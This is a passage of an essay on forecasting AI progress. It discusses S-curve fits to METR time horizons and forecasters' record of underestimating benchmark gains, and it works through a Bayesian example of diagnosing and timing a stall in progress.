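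Ge and colleagues' curve for METR's time horizons is steepest five and a half months before the release of the newest model in their data. Their two-part model gave nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it would have taken months of new data to choose between them. But Claude Mythos Preview exceeded both forecasts in April 2026.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower limit, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. Some forecasters distrust any ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint, but the date of the midpoint usually comes from the same fit.

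S-curves work better when the ceiling comes from outside the data being fitted. An epidemic forecaster starts with a bound, because a disease can't infect more people than there are. METR has no such bound for time horizons, and it rejects logistic fits because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the actual ceiling is far away.

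### The record of AI forecasters

In recent years, AI forecasters have mostly predicted less progress than occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. He asked several groups to predict scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, both underestimated progress. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

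In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

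| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
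| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and both matter for diagnosing stalls. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a score from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20. Anyone who counts percentage points will see almost no progress early in a steady exponential rise.

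The record is less one-sided for short forecasts by people who follow the field closely. Epoch AI scored predictions for 2025 by 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 actual) and on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. It was too low on a cybersecurity test (62 per cent forecast, 82 actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They also underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

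By its own count, the annual State of AI Report had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. A hit rate alone doesn't show whether the misses were too bold or too timid, but the format of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) can. *Hurtling through 2026* covers five areas, and in each it gives an easier task an 80 per cent chance of success by the end of the year and a harder one a 20 per cent chance. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to succeed. If all ten did, the forecaster had expected too little.

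These scores all come from years when AI was improving quickly, so anybody who always guessed high would have done well. They don't measure how well forecasters recognise a stall. Older cases suggest that forecasters are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic during a stall. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself within a few years, many Go enthusiasts in 1997 expected strong programs too early, and the chip industry expected X-ray machines in the 1980s.

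### Updating on two pieces of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how a forecaster might combine the tests. Every number in this example is invented.

Progress has stalled, and a forecaster thinks an input limit and a method limit equally likely. A company then trains a larger model with the same method, and the gain is as big as earlier scaling would predict. The forecaster puts the chance of this result at 0.8 under an input limit. Under a method limit it is 0.2 rather than zero, because the measurement is noisy and the company may have quietly improved its recipe. The probability of an input limit becomes

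(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The forecaster then learns that no known input had slowed before the stall. That would be likely under a method limit, say 0.7. Under an input limit it has a chance of only 0.2, which allows for shortages like Watt's cylinder, where the need outgrew the supply. The probability falls to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.53

After two informative tests, the forecaster is almost back at even odds. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final probability, but the quality of the evidence does. If the company had changed its recipe as well as its scale, the first result might have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 under the two hypotheses, and the final probability would be 30 per cent.

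When two findings conflict this strongly, the list of explanations may be too short. Suppose the forecaster had started with 40 per cent on an input limit, 40 per cent on a method limit and 20 per cent on a measurement ceiling. If the stall was only a saturated test, a scale-up scored on a wider test should pay off (0.8), and there is no reason for any input to have slowed (0.7). The three products are

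- input limit: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064
- method limit: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056
- measurement ceiling: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112

Dividing each figure by their total gives 28, 24 and 48 per cent. The explanation that began as the least likely is now well ahead, so the forecaster should check the measure of progress next.

### From a diagnosis to a forecast

Suppose the forecaster checks the yardstick and rules out a measurement ceiling, which restores the 53 per cent for an input limit. The two remaining explanations imply different waiting times, so the forecast is a weighted mixture:

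chance that the stall has ended = 0.53 × (chance if input limit) + 0.47 × (chance if method limit)

When an input is the limit, the length of a slowdown depends on supply. If the scarce input is chips and a very large data centre is due to open in about 18 months, progress will probably pick up in the year or so after it opens.

A method limit has no delivery date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where the forecaster knows nothing else, by which something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The Transformer dates from 2017, so the median wait for an equally important invention is about nine more years. The figures in the essay match the formula

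chance within t years = t / (t + age)

which gives 3 / (3 + 9), or 25 per cent, within three years.

The answer depends heavily on which invention the age is counted from. If reasoning training, from 2024, was important enough to count, the age is two years and the chance within three years is 60 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues also note that critics have attacked estimates based only on age. The rule is best treated as a starting point, to be replaced by evidence about particular new methods.

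The table uses the nine-year version, with an invented schedule for the chips.

| Years from now | Ended, if input limit | Ended, if method limit | Mixture at 80% input limit | Mixture at 53% input limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| 2 | 70% | 18% | 60% | 46% |
| 3 | 85% | 25% | 73% | 57% |
| 5 | 95% | 36% | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 53% | 90% | 77% |

The median wait in the last column is between two and three years, but it is a poor summary because the stall will probably either end soon after the data centre opens or last much longer. There is a 23 per cent chance that it outlasts the decade.

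The mixture also updates itself. If the stall continues for three years, long after the chips arrived, an input limit has become much less likely:

(0.53 × 0.15) / (0.53 × 0.15 + 0.47 × 0.75) = 0.18

At the start, the forecaster gave the stall a 46 per cent chance of ending within two years. After three years without progress, the chance of it ending in the next two years is about 24 per cent. Because the input explanation came with a delivery date, its supporters can't defend it by asking for more time.

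Allowing for permanent stalls has little effect on the figures for the early years. If a fifth of method-limited stalls never end, the three-year figure falls from 57 to 55 per cent and the ten-year figure from 77 to 72 per cent.

A full forecast also needs to estimate how fast progress will be after the slowdown ends. When an input limit lifts, capability should grow about as fast as the new supply allows. After a change of method, the pace is harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten expects a new method to start where the old one stopped and continue at the same rate, after a few months in which laboratories try ideas they already have. The historical cases give little support for such a short wait, though experiments are much faster now than they were for Watt or the speech researchers. The pace also didn't always stay the same. After 2006, Go programs gained far more from each doubling of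 computing than before, so a forecast based on the old rate would have been much too low.
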